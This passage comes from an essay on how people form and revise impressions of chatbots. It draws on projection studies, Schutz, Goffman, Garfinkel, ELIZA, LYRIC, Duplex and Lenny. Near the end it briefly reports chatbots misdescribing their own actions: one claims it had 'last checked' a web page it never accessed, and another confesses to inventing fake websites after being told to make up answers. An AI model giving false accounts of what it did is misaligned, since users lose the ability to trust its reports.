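where *λ* runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). People then treat the result as an exam mark. Suppose an able candidate gets easy questions right 99% of the time and hard ones 60%, while a weak candidate manages 80% and 20%. A failure on an easy question is 20 times as likely from the weak candidate (20% against 1%), but a failure on a hard one is only twice as likely (80% against 40%). Starting from even odds, the easy failure makes it 95% likely that the candidate is weak, and the hard one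 67%. Successes work the other way, so getting a hard question right says more than getting an easy one right.

It is reasonable to expect a student to do better on easy problems than on hard ones. To see whether people apply the same reasoning to AI, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 problems from international school mathematics tests. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of them right, and adults recruited online got about 67%. ChatGPT failed about as often on problems that people found easy as on those they found hard. Yet when 911 people predicted its results, they gave it roughly a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. For each additional percentage point of people who failed a problem, the predicted chance that ChatGPT would solve it fell by 0.32 points. The drop was about twice as large when they predicted the results of a randomly chosen person. People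 also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and gained more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

Projection of this kind can lead to bad decisions about when to use an AI. In a second experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between a human and an AI. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans were right 78% of the time on the easy ones and 23% on the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to choose the human for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. But 34% of people ended up choosing the AI for everything when it had a name and typed out its answers, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box". Dreyfuss and Raux take this as a sign that a humanlike presentation encourages projection, though it might just have made people trust the AI more, which would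 also lead more of them to choose it every time.

They found a similar pattern outside the laboratory with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. Roughly 900 current or expecting parents saw real exchanges in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but some mistakes were ones a person might have made. For example, a chatbot asked which brand of car seat to buy might make a humanlike mistake by explaining where in the car to put the seat, or a strange one by recommending a baby food. After humanlike mistakes, 49% of the parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% after strange ones. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, but the parents had seen only failures, and a reply about baby food is a fair reason to suspect that a program has not followed the question.

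A later experiment did not find the expected extra penalty for mistakes on easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, and made one, three or five errors. Participants then bid money for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and people who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could well be due to chance.

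Anthis and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between whether a system's pattern of failures matches what people expect and how clearly people can see that pattern. A calculator is quite unlike a person, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it does. In this experiment the pattern was easy to see because the diagrams were ordered by complexity, in one direction or the other, whereas participants in the mathematics study saw only one result before they revised their prediction. How hard a task is for humans may matter most when people have little other evidence, much like the tenant.

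### Predicting what a chatbot would choose

So far the predictions have concerned capacities. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) studied predictions about dispositions, such as generosity and willingness to take risks. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine decisions with tokens worth real money. They then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot deciding for a busy human user, and earned a bonus for coming within 10%. They read the instructions given to the chatbot, which was GPT-4o, but saw none of its choices.

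| Decision | People's own average | Their prediction for the chatbot | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, when the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Number chosen when the aim is to guess two-thirds of the average | 51 | 49 | 24 |

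In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose themselves than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues measure this with a score that is 0 when the prediction equals the human average and 1 when it equals the model's:

1 − |*P* − *Y*| / (|*P* − *Y*| + |*P* − *X*|)

Here *P* is the average prediction, *Y* the model's average choice and *X* the human one. For the plain gift of tokens, the average prediction was 17.3 tokens from the model's average choice and 4.4 from the human one, which gives a score of 0.20. This was the best of the nine results, and the worst was 0.08. The score ignores direction, which makes the result for the bet in the table look better than it is. People predicted that the chatbot would take more risk than they did, and it took far less.

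People's predictions also followed their own choices. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that the chatbot would give about 3.5 more. Generous people also predicted a more generous chatbot in a tenth decision that they had never made themselves, so they were not just repeating their own answers from memory. In the same way, a cautious tenant might expect the chatbot to advise settling with her landlord. People who used AI more often were no better at predicting its choices.

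These participants saw only the instructions, so the experiment tested their first guess about the model, not how they would revise it. Assuming that someone will choose roughly as you would is quite a good first guess about other people. In a follow-up, 300 new participants predicted each other's choices. They relied on their own preferences to about the same degree, and their predictions were considerably more accurate. The guess fails for GPT-4o partly because the model combined dispositions in an unusual way. It gave strangers more than people did but cooperated far less often in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Anyone who concluded from its giving that it was kind would have expected more cooperation.

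GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and it answered here without reasoning first, so these gaps may differ in size for current systems. He and colleagues expect the link between people's own choices and their predictions to last longer. People with different preferences cannot all be right about the same chatbot, however well its developer has trained it.

### Is the human template a mistake?

Dreyfuss and Raux think projection can be reasonable. A person with only a vague idea of which tasks are hard for an AI does well to combine it with something they know better, such as which tasks are hard for humans. Their formula follows from this reasoning. The accuracy of the guess depends on how well human difficulty matches the AI's, and in their set of mathematics problems the two did not match at all.

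Later studies often find that people and models have difficulty with the same things. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested people and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on 160 items about finding the likeliest explanation. They tended to get the same items wrong, with a correlation of 0.668. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), seven sentence structures had almost the same order of difficulty for OpenAI's o4-mini as for people, though seven is a small number to rank. On deliberately confusing computer code, *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports correlations with human difficulty of 0.30 to 0.47 for small reasoning models and close to zero for models without reasoning training. On tasks like these, assuming that a model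 will struggle where people do would lead to better predictions than ignoring human difficulty.

The match between what people and models find difficult may weaken as models improve. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used an open model's internal activity to estimate how difficult each question was for it. The longer the model reasoned, the less these estimates agreed with how difficult students found the same questions. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgements got wrong, so a user who assumed it couldn't solve them would usually have been mistaken.

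Models also still fail strangely on some easy items. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on finding words that fit given spelling rules. More than 80% of people found "loll" and "illicit", but the models missed each word 98.3% of the time. The human template is therefore only partly reliable. What is harder for people is often harder for a model too, but a model's failure at something easy does not show that it will fail at everything harder, as it usually would for a student. The tenant has good reason to check the chatbot's next sum, but much less reason to reject its reading of her lease.

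A reasonable first guess becomes a mistake if people keep it despite contrary evidence. After 16 rounds of feedback, Kelly's participants still saw too little difference between the AI's strong and weak topics. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found that people revise their beliefs about an AI's accuracy at about half the rate that probability theory implies. Experts may also be slow to revise their beliefs. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers who see a model answer like a person on one task may expect its performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would.

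Other chatbots might be a better guide to an unfamiliar chatbot than people are. In the spelling study, models resembled one another in which puzzles were hard for them more than any of them resembled humans, although the paper includes the caveat that it measured the two kinds of similarity at different levels of detail. A user who has learned where one chatbot tends to make mistakes may therefore know something useful about the next one.

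## The view that people fit a chatbot to a known type

Before the chatbot answered anything, the tenant assumed that it would reply at once, stay polite and know some law. Sociologists who follow the philosopher Alfred Schutz (1899–1959) explain such expectations by typification, which means seeing someone or something as an instance of a familiar type and expecting it to behave like that type. On this view, a user's impression of a chatbot starts from what they take it to be, perhaps a search engine, a clerk or an adviser. Its replies then fit that type or conflict with it.

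### Partners and contemporaries

In *The Phenomenology of the Social World* (1932), Schutz tried to explain how people understand each other in everyday life, because he thought the sociologist Max Weber had left this unexamined. He argued that everyone has a stock of knowledge, much of it learned from others, and understands every new experience through the types it contains, such as dogs, doctors and birthday parties.

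How much people rely on a type depends on how they know the other person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Schutz* distinguishes "consociates", who share the same time and are physically present to each other, from "contemporaries", who share only the time. Consociates revise their types of each other immediately. People know contemporaries by inference from sources such as letters or reports, and the more anonymous a contemporary is, the greater the risk of misunderstanding.

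Schutz's best-known example of a contemporary is the postal clerk. Someone who posts a letter expects certain people to read the address and send the letter on. He doesn't know who they are and doesn't need to, because he relies on what postal clerks typically do. Types range from intimate to anonymous, with an absent friend near the intimate end and the postal clerk well towards the anonymous end.

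In *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), Berger and Luckmann describe how people who meet see each other as types and revise those types as they interact. In their example, an American salesman takes a visitor to be a European, a buyer and a jovial fellow, so he plans a night on the town before trying to sell him anything. He has to change the plan when the visitor turns out to be a self-righteous moralist whose apparent joviality was contempt for American salesmen. Without such a challenge, the salesman's types would "hold until further notice". The visitor also sees the salesman as a type, an ingratiating American, and either man can upset the other's view. Berger and Luckmann call this a negotiation. Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist who drew on Schutz, studied such exchanges as they unfold.

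People find it harder to keep fitting someone to the wrong type in person, where they get so much evidence at once. Berger and Luckmann imagine a man who is convinced that someone dislikes him. Face to face, the other person's behaviour may force him to change his mind, but he can more easily dismiss friendly words in a letter as insincere. Frequent contact doesn't always lead people to see someone as an individual, though. A man may see his newspaper vendor as often as his wife, yet the vendor can remain fairly anonymous to him because he is less important and they aren't close.

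### Where a chatbot belongs

Schutz died before the first chatbots, and Berger and Luckmann wrote about relations between people. Including a chatbot in their scheme therefore extends it, and the chatbot could reasonably go in any of several places.

A chatbot resembles a consociate because it answers within seconds and responds to what the user has just written. If the tenant writes that she is afraid of losing her home, the next reply changes in response. It can also immediately contradict the type she has fitted it to, for instance by saying it isn't a lawyer when she addresses it as one. But she and the chatbot aren't in the same place, and she gets none of the expressions and gestures that make face-to-face evidence rich. Schutz also thought that consociates grow older together, each following the other's life as it unfolds. She can't follow a chatbot this way because it has no life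 between conversations, though it may store notes on past ones.

Text on a screen looks more like correspondence. If the comparison holds, the tenant can easily dismiss the sympathy in the deposit reply as conventional wording. But a correspondent is someone the reader might one day meet. Berger and Luckmann distinguish contemporaries one may well meet, such as business competitors abroad, from those one is unlikely to meet, such as the Queen of England. Even an unlikely meeting with the Queen would provide evidence missing from letters, whereas a user has no fuller way of meeting a chatbot than through their exchanges.

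The postal clerk is a better match in one respect, because millions of people use the same system and many of them only want a service. Berger and Luckmann describe a friend, Henry, who has typically English tastes and manners but in person keeps breaking through the type and showing himself as an individual. Getting to know a chatbot better reveals less individuality than one might expect. Suppose the tenant notices that the chatbot ends every answer by offering more help. Other users of the same model probably get the same offer, so she has learned about a narrower type, though she may think she has found a personal quirk. Only what depends on her own messages, settings and stored notes is particular to her chatbot.

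People may, however, tell a chatbot about money troubles they would rarely mention to a postal clerk. Berger and Luckmann hold that interest and intimacy can make someone less anonymous. By extension, a person who confides in a chatbot every night should come to see it as an individual, even though strangers are confiding in the same model.

A chatbot's reply might also be an object that expresses what somebody meant. In an example from Berger and Luckmann, a man quarrels with an enemy and wakes that night to find a knife in the wall above his bed. The knife expresses the enemy's anger, although the man never saw it thrown, and other people can read it the same way. The sympathy in the deposit reply could likewise express the intentions of whoever wrote the system prompt. Berger and Luckmann add that it can be hard to tell what an object expresses when its makers are strangers, as they are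 to the tenant. The comparison also partly fails because nobody at the company wrote the reply about her lease, whereas a person did throw the knife.

Between people, quick response, bodily presence and shared history usually come together, so Schutz had little reason to separate them. A chatbot responds quickly but has hardly any bodily presence or shared history with the user. It is probably best described as an anonymous type that responds like a partner. It remains unclear whether users give up a wrong type nearly as fast as people who meet in person, as they should if quick response is what corrects types, or hold on to it as correspondents do, as they should if correction takes a body or a shared history. The trivia players in the study by Kelly and colleagues were slow to revise, like correspondents, but they never talked to the AI.

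Some scholars of Schutz think that types cannot fully explain even how people relate to each other. Strassheim (2024) argues that following types makes a person only passively open to someone else, and that everyday relations also need an active openness, a tendency to look beyond types. The tenant is passively open if she changes her mind after the wrong sum. If she starts asking the chatbot odd questions to find out what it is like, her type of it does not explain why. In *Yearning for a You*, Lagerkvist (2024) suggests that the motive is a "relational expectancy", a longing for someone to be there, which people bring to chatbots, and that deception alone therefore does not explain why they treat the machine as a person. The idea comes from an experimental essay and would not apply to everyone who wants a sum done.

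### Expressions given and given off

Erving Goffman (1956), in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, asked how people control the impressions that others form of them. He compared social life to theatre. When someone joins a group, the others look for information that helps them define the situation, so that they know what he will expect of them and what they can expect of him. Goffman distinguished two kinds of expression that supply this information. The expressions a person *gives* are mainly words, used openly to convey their meaning. The expressions he *gives off* are actions that others treat as symptoms of what he is like, because they assume he had a reason for them other than conveying that information.

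Observers check the behavior a person can control against the behavior he seems unable to control. On the Shetland island where Goffman did his fieldwork, a crofter's wife would listen politely to a visitor praising her food while watching how eagerly he ate.

Thompson (2016), in a summary of *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, divides a performer's front into setting, appearance and manner. A doctor's front might consist of a consulting room, a white coat and a calm voice. By extension, a chatbot's would be the website or app, the name and logo, and the demeanour of its replies. Thompson adds that teams stage most performances and protect them by keeping secrets. A chatbot's developer and deployer fit that description well, and they keep the system prompt backstage.

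Identifying what a chatbot gives off is harder. The visitor's appetite was a useful check on his compliments because he had less control over it. A chatbot's apologies, hesitations and jokes come from the same process as its answers, and a deployer can change its tone with a line of instructions. The tenant therefore learns little by checking the chatbot's kind words against its tone.

Goffman defines the expressions someone gives off by how observers treat them, so a chatbot can give them off too. He also warns that the distinction between expressions given and given off has only "initial validity", since people can fake involuntary signs. He quotes a novel in which Preedy, an Englishman on a Spanish beach, handles his book so that anyone who looks can see he is reading Homer in translation. In practice, the features of a chatbot's output that matter are those that are hardest to stage.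 These may include the wrong total, which presumably nobody chose to make an impression, and contradictory answers to the same question. Even errors are an imperfect guide, since someone may have planted them, as Jones and colleagues did.

The theatre comparison also suggests why a small error can do a lot of damage. Goffman compares such an error to an off-key note that spoils the tone of a whole performance. Even a sympathetic audience that knows a slip is meaningless can briefly lose faith, because the slip contradicts the impression the performer is giving. By this reasoning, the size of the error in the tenant's sum matters less than its clash with the chatbot's front as a careful adviser. The same slip from a chatbot with the front of a playful companion should bother her less.

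Performers also make routine encounters seem unique. Goffman mentions the doctor who has to pretend to remember which tablets he prescribed. He also quotes an American etiquette book of 1839, which warns that a guest greeted with "glad to see you" will feel some resentment if he hears the host say it to twenty other people. A chatbot greets far more people than that. If the tenant saw the same sympathetic opening in her neighbour's conversation, she would probably find her own less warm, which would be easy to test.

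*The Presentation of Self* can also be applied without treating the chatbot as the performer. *The presentation of self in the age of ChatGPT* (2025) treats workers as the performers and AI as a prop. Workers use it to edit, summarise and write first drafts, and they manage what clients and colleagues learn about that use. The audience forms an impression of the worker, not the AI. This account fits the letter that the chatbot drafted for the tenant to send to her landlord, who will judge her by it. It fits her own conversation with the chatbot less well, because there she was the audience. The paper's evidence consists of anecdotes and industry reports, and its authors deliberately used AI heavily in writing it, as an example of their subject.

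### Can a performer be a friend?

Some philosophers have used Goffman's work to argue that people can be friends with robots. Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not "electric" (characters)*, reconstructs their argument from several works, chiefly by John Danaher and Mark Coeckelbergh, so none of them necessarily holds every part of it. In this argument, friends show that they care through acts such as listening and giving comfort, and they remain friends even if they sometimes hide boredom or tell a white lie. Nobody can look inside a friend's mind to check what they feel. If a consistent and convincing performance is enough from a human, it should therefore be enough from a robot.

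Coggins replies that Goffman did not think people perform all the time. Her main evidence is research on "passing", which means hiding an identity that others might hold against you. She imagines a gay man who passes as straight at work, comes to trust one colleague and tells them the truth. He cannot keep up the performance while telling them, and telling them invites friendship. She concludes that friendship requires honestly disclosing something about one's life, and that robots can only play the part of a friend because they experience nothing and so have no life to disclose.

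This is a good answer to anyone who infers from friends' occasional performances that friendship is a performance. Her own condition is less well supported. She grants that Goffman does not discuss the subject directly, so she relies on what he implies and on later studies of passing. People also tell true stories about themselves to charm others, so an honest disclosure can be part of a performance. Her conclusion also assumes that robots have no experiences, which sociology cannot establish. Someone who rejected that assumption could accept her condition and still believe that robots can be friends.

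The two sides disagree about what friendship is, but neither denies that a skilful performance can make a robot look like a friend. Coggins compares people who believe they have a robot friend to customers who think a friendly waiter likes them personally. The customers notice the smiles but overlook that smiling is part of the waiter's job. In Schutz's terms, which Coggins does not use, they have applied the type "friend" to someone who fits the type "waiter".

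### Expectations before behaviour

Asch's students formed an impression from a list of traits, but typification starts before people know any traits. According to Goffman, people who already know someone predict his behaviour by assuming that his psychological traits will persist. With a stranger, people look for clues that let them apply their experience of similar people or "untested stereotypes". They may also assume that only certain kinds of people turn up in a given setting. By extension, a first-time user should have a fairly definite impression of a chatbot before it has done anything, based on the type they fit it to. A theory of how people combine observed traits does not predict this.

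People certainly have such expectations. Kelly's trivia players expected the AI to beat them even when they had seen no scores. But typification has trouble explaining the predictions that He and colleagues collected, which were close to the participants' own choices. A type such as "calculating machine" should have produced predictions further from those choices. Perhaps the participants pictured a sensible person deciding on someone's behalf, though it is easy to find a type that fits once the results are known.

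A type gives people a first estimate of a chatbot, which they update as they learn, but it also defines the situation and so guides how they behave. Someone who takes a chatbot for a search engine may type three keywords, while someone who takes it for an adviser explains her circumstances and perhaps says thank you. They will get different replies, so the type each user assumes helps to produce the evidence by which she judges it.

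The type view's distinctive prediction about revision is that the tenant will switch to another type she already knows. If she were averaging evidence, the wrong sum would lower her opinion a little. The salesman in the example instead reinterpreted the joviality he had already seen. The tenant might similarly decide that the chatbot was a fluent text generator all along, and reread its deposit advice as guesswork. Some of Asch's listeners made the same kind of reinterpretation when they heard "evasive", so a sudden reinterpretation doesn't prove that people are using types.

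### Is typification testable?

Nobody can observe a type directly, which makes the theory hard to refute. A sociologist can say that a user who forgives a mistake saw the chatbot as an eager assistant, and that a user who doesn't saw it as a calculator.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected more broadly to Weber's method of "understanding" because he thought it relied on introspection that nobody could control or verify. Schutz defended the method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed that social scientists must validate their theories, and that Weber would have been wrong if by "understanding" he had meant empathy with hidden mental states. But he thought Nagel had assumed that the methods of natural science suit social life without first examining social life itself.

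Schutz also accepted rules for testing scientific claims, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Schutz*. Claims must derive, directly or indirectly, from tested observation, which in the study of culture mainly means interpreting what informants say. The people an account describes must also be able to understand it. These are weak tests of an explanation, because the tenant could understand several incompatible accounts of why she stopped trusting the chatbot and agree with the wrong one.

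A better reply is that researchers can identify the type in advance. Before the first message, they could ask people what familiar thing they expect the chatbot to resemble and how they would react if it made a mistake. Everyone would then read the same conversation, in which the chatbot gets a sum wrong. If people who expected a calculator reacted the same way as people who expected a well-read friend, that would count against typification. It would be better still to randomly assign people to read a description of the chatbot as one or the other, because people who already expect a calculator may differ in other ways from those who expect a friend.

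Sociologists have been slow to run such studies. In *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, Campos-Castillo (2026) finds that sociology publishes less on chatbots than computer science, medicine, psychology or communication. But sociologists do have a way to state their expectations beforehand, since affect control theorists already use surveys to measure the feelings a population attaches to labels such as "chatbot" and "friend".

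## The view that a chatbot's apparent character is made turn by turn

A type gives the tenant expectations of an adviser, but it doesn't settle how she should interpret the answer "1,185". She could take it as a slip or, if she still thinks the chatbot is careful, check her contract for a charge of 100 that she has missed. Her reading depends on the conversation so far and on what comes next. Harold Garfinkel (1917–2011) founded ethnomethodology, the study of the methods by which people make sense of one another in everyday life. On this view, the tenant and the chatbot produce its apparent character together, one turn at a time, and she contributes more than it does, rather than detecting a character it already has.

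Garfinkel called one of these methods the documentary method of interpretation. People treat each utterance as evidence, or a "document", of an underlying pattern, and then use the pattern to decide what the utterance means. For example, a user who takes a chatbot's sympathetic opening as a sign of a kind adviser hears a later blunt sentence as frankness. Many of the patterns come from typification, and people use the documentary method to keep the pattern and the words consistent with each other.

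Garfinkel's collaborator Harvey Sacks founded conversation analysis, which examines recorded talk turn by turn. Each turn shows how the speaker understood the one before. If someone asks what you are doing tomorrow and you reply, "Sorry, I'm busy," you have treated the question as an invitation. The other person can still say that it was only a question.

### Advice from random numbers

In the late 1950s, Garfinkel told ten students that they were trying out a new kind of psychotherapy. Each student described a serious personal problem to a supposed trainee counsellor, then asked him yes-or-no questions over a microphone. The answers came from a table of random numbers. After each answer, the student commented on it where the counsellor could not hear.

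The students heard the counsellor's answers as advice. Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Down*, quote Garfinkel's report that the students often knew at a glance what the counsellor meant, "not what he had uttered". When an answer puzzled them, they asked another question to find out what he meant, or waited for later answers to explain it. Contradictory answers made some students suspicious. Their suspicion faded if the next answer happened to fit, but if they stayed suspicious, the answers became what Garfinkel called "mere speech".

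The students inferred an adviser with intentions even from a bare yes, which conveys almost no demeanour. This is some evidence against the view that humanlike manner triggers social responses, although the students believed they were talking to a person. The answers were also easy to make sense of, because either answer fits most yes-or-no questions. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 2.3*, an essay on early chatbots, argues that a slightly wider choice of answers would have ruined the effect, because even the stock replies of a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy, would soon have produced too many that made no sense.

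### ELIZA, LYRIC and the search for trouble

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966. The program looked for keywords in what the user typed, chose the highest-ranked one, and used a rule to turn the sentence into a reply. If a user typed "I am unhappy", it could ask whether coming here would help them not to be unhappy. If it found no keyword, it might print "Please go on".

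ELIZA's rules were in separate scripts. The most famous, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' statements back into questions. This role hid how little knowledge the program contained. Weizenbaum noted that if a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, though the same remark would seem odd from almost anyone else.

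Garfinkel worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968. In 1969 he worked with LYRIC, a program designed to teach physics and mathematics, at the University of California, Los Angeles. He never published this work, but Eisenmann and colleagues reconstructed it from the printouts, recordings and letters in his archive.

Garfinkel and his student William Korn wrote scripts for LYRIC that caused trouble. One replied "Your what?" whenever the user typed "my", even if the user was describing problems with his mother. Two others randomised the replies. They also caused trouble as users. Korn typed the words of a Beatles song, and Garfinkel typed little except hesitations such as "Uh" and "Well". LYRIC replied that it understood perfectly, and later asked whether he had always felt that way. Eventually it printed that its opinion wasn't important, and then "MACHINE DOWN".

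Eisenmann and colleagues use what Garfinkel called Trust Conditions to explain why he wanted this result. People in a conversation assume that they are all following the same rules and that the others assume this too. They treat a partner as competent until the partner shows otherwise. They let small oddities pass and try to repair misunderstandings, for example by rephrasing. People don't notice these assumptions while they hold. Garfinkel had long studied them by breaking them, and a program that broke down after several odd turns showed him where its imitation of a competent partner failed.

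This account of Garfinkel's purpose is partly inference, since he left only brief notes on the LYRIC runs. In the runs that Eisenmann and colleagues describe, Garfinkel and Korn did the typing themselves, so the printouts show how a program fails but not how an ordinary user's impression changes when it does. In a 1966 grant proposal, Garfinkel suggested a better test, which would vary whether users believed their partner was a person or a machine. The LYRIC runs probably stopped when a funding application failed.

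### Were ELIZA's users deluded?

Some of Weizenbaum's office workers knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted time alone with it. He concluded that a short exposure could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Writers on computing later used the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a simple program with understanding.

The case for calling the impression a delusion starts with the fact that users who thought ELIZA understood them were wrong. The program had rules for responding to the word "mother" but no knowledge of mothers. The impression also depended on a lack of evidence, and it looks very much like a mistake because a few minutes of play can destroy it. Weizenbaum observed that users had too little time with the program to find its limits, and Wardrip-Fruin points out that anyone who plays with it for longer soon finds them. In his example, a user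 types that ELIZA is going to repeat what he says as a question, and he gets back a question about what makes him think so.

Garfinkel's side can answer that calling this a "delusion" only marks people as wrong, without explaining how they came to find sense in the replies. The word also doesn't fit the office workers well, because they knew what ELIZA was. Eisenmann and colleagues allow that the workers may simply have liked the privacy. People also look for a purpose behind vague remarks when they talk to each other, since nobody can see into another mind. In Garfinkel's account, ELIZA supplied one half of each exchange, and you couldn't understand its half without "the other violinist", the person using it.

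Sherry Turkle's interviews with users, published in 1984, partly support both sides. Some users tried to trick ELIZA into revealing that it was a machine, but many more avoided questions that would make it talk nonsense. These users had partly seen through the program, as the sceptics would expect, but kept the conversation going anyway.

The two readings mostly address different questions. Garfinkel wanted to know how people come to treat something as real, and left open whether it was. In a 1964 discussion, Erving Goffman said that witches are obviously not real and that sociologists should correct people who believe in them. Garfinkel told Goffman that he had "god damn better believe in witches", meaning that a sociologist's job is to explain how a community makes witches real for its members. That rule is sensible for studying why a user finds a program sympathetic, but it doesn't help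 the tenant, who needs to know whether the chatbot can read a lease.

Eisenmann and colleagues overstate their case when they write that questions of competence "are not located inside the machine". People decide together whom to treat as competent, but the DOCTOR script could not have interpreted a contract, however much a user cooperated with it.

### Partner or object?

Researchers have since recorded people with more capable machines. Muhle's *Robots as addressable non-persons* analyses the first 33 seconds of a couple's encounter with Nadine, a humanlike robot in a computer museum. When the man came in, Nadine waved, and he smiled and nodded as he would to a person. Then the robot froze, and he stopped smiling, read the sign on its desk and told the woman that he didn't know what to ask. She leaned over the microphone and, without a greeting, asked how old it was. Nadine replied that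 it looked 30 but was made in 2015, and the man said it looked 50.

In Muhle's term, the couple treated Nadine as an "addressable non-person". They expected it to understand and answer questions, but didn't act as though it had feelings to hurt. They settled on this within half a minute by trying things out and watching how it responded.

The category may fit these two visitors better than the rest, most of whom were more polite, at least at the start. Muhle's team recorded 203 encounters, and visitors spoke to the robot in all but 19. They skipped the greeting in about 40% of cases, and fewer than 20% began with a teasing question like the woman's.

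People may also treat a machine differently when the activity is familiar. Martin Porcheron and colleagues argued, from recordings of Amazon's Alexa in people's homes, that using such a device isn't a conversation. When Alexa mistakes an instruction for a question, for example, users treat its reply as faulty output they have to fix. Korbut (2023), in *How Conversational are "Conversational Agents"?*, studied the openings of 100 calls to a chatbot that answers a Russian city's information line. He concludes that the callers did treat the chatbot as a conversational partner, judging by how they worded their inquiries and dealt with silences and overlapping speech. They said what they would like to know, whereas Alexa's users tell it what to do.

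Part of this dispute is about definitions. Korbut counts an exchange as a conversation if at least one participant can understand every turn as part of one. The exchanges between Garfinkel's students and their counsellor would meet that standard, even though a table of random numbers determined the counsellor's answers.

### Suspecting a machine

The documentary method also works in reverse, when people decide they are hearing a machine and then find evidence for it. In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phones businesses to make bookings. The audience laughed in delight when Duplex murmured "mhm" to a hairdresser, a sound nobody would notice from a person.

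Later that year, a recording of a restaurant booking supposedly made by Duplex appeared online. Commenters pointed out what they took to be signs of a machine, such as a 1.5-second pause near the start and the caller's directness. One person joked that it was just a human talking to a human, and another told him that he had been fooled. The caller was in fact human, as Google also used human callers. Only people who already suspected a machine took the pause as a sign of one.

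The opposite mistake, taking a machine for a person, can last longer. Lenny is a program that wastes telemarketers' time by playing recordings of an old man who says he can barely hear. After a few opening lines, it repeats the same 12 phrases until the caller gives up. Merve Sahin, Marc Relieu and Aurélien Francillon transcribed 200 of these calls, which lasted ten minutes on average. In only 5% of the calls, the caller said they had realised they were talking to a machine, though others may have realised it and hung up without saying so. The repetition could have exposed the program, but when Lenny told the same story twice, some callers decided that he was senile.

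### Asking a model to explain itself

ELIZA usually failed when a user challenged it, but a large language model can almost always produce an apology, a correction or an excuse that fits the complaint. Erdal's master's thesis, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025), examines how users interpret these replies. The data come from WildChat, a public collection of 990,372 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Erdal found 24 conversations in which users pursued an error over several turns, and analysed six closely.

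These users responded to errors in four ways:

- They contradicted the model, sometimes keeping the right answer to themselves.
- They tested it with questions whose answers they already knew.
- They proposed an explanation for the error and asked the model to confirm it.
- They complained.

One user corrected the catalogue number of an asteroid and then asked, "did you hallucinate?" The model answered no, and the user politely disagreed. Another user, after getting three dead links in a row, called the model both "a robot" and "mister" in the complaint that gives the thesis its title. Erdal proposes the word "socioinstrument" for something that people treat as a faulty tool but also hold accountable for its faults.

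A chatbot's replies can change the character that the user sees. The model with the dead links suggested that the page might have changed since it "last checked", although it had never checked any page. In another conversation, a user asked whether some useless download links were fake websites that the model had made up. It replied "You got me there!" and apologised for misleading him. His last message was "Dick move dude". In two turns, the assistant had gone from seeming incompetent to seeming a capable liar, although the user had no new evidence about why the links had failed.

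In that example, though, the user had begun with a long prompt telling the model to adopt an edgy personality and to make up answers when it didn't know them. The model was right that the websites were fake, but its confession also suited that personality, and nothing shows that it had planned to deceive him.

An apology is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot tends to admit mistakes. Erdal cites a test in which Ole Pütz and Elena Esposito asked a model whether 9791 is a prime number. The model said no. When they asked whether it was sure, it apologised and said that 9791 is prime, which is correct. When they asked again, it apologised and went back to its first answer. If the chatbot apologises when the tenant points out the wrong total, she learns little unless she also sees what it does when she objects to a correct one. The models in both studies are now old, and Erdal expects invented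 links to be rarer in systems that can search the web.

Users can also help build a character they don't believe in. A physiotherapist who had moved from China to Australia practised interviews with GPT-4o, which played the same 45-year-old woman with neck pain three times, as a Chinese, an Australian and an Indian patient. When the Chinese patient said that her parents lived with her and helped her, the physiotherapist said "okay" and changed the subject because, she later explained, she had thought this was a stereotype. She also thought the Australian patient's supportive partner and weekend barbecues were stereotypes, but during the conversation she laughed along and listed ways the partner could help. She had only ever met one Indian patient, a man, but when the Indian patient said that she was a housewife, the physiotherapist soon attributed the woman's wish to recover to all the housework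 she had to do.

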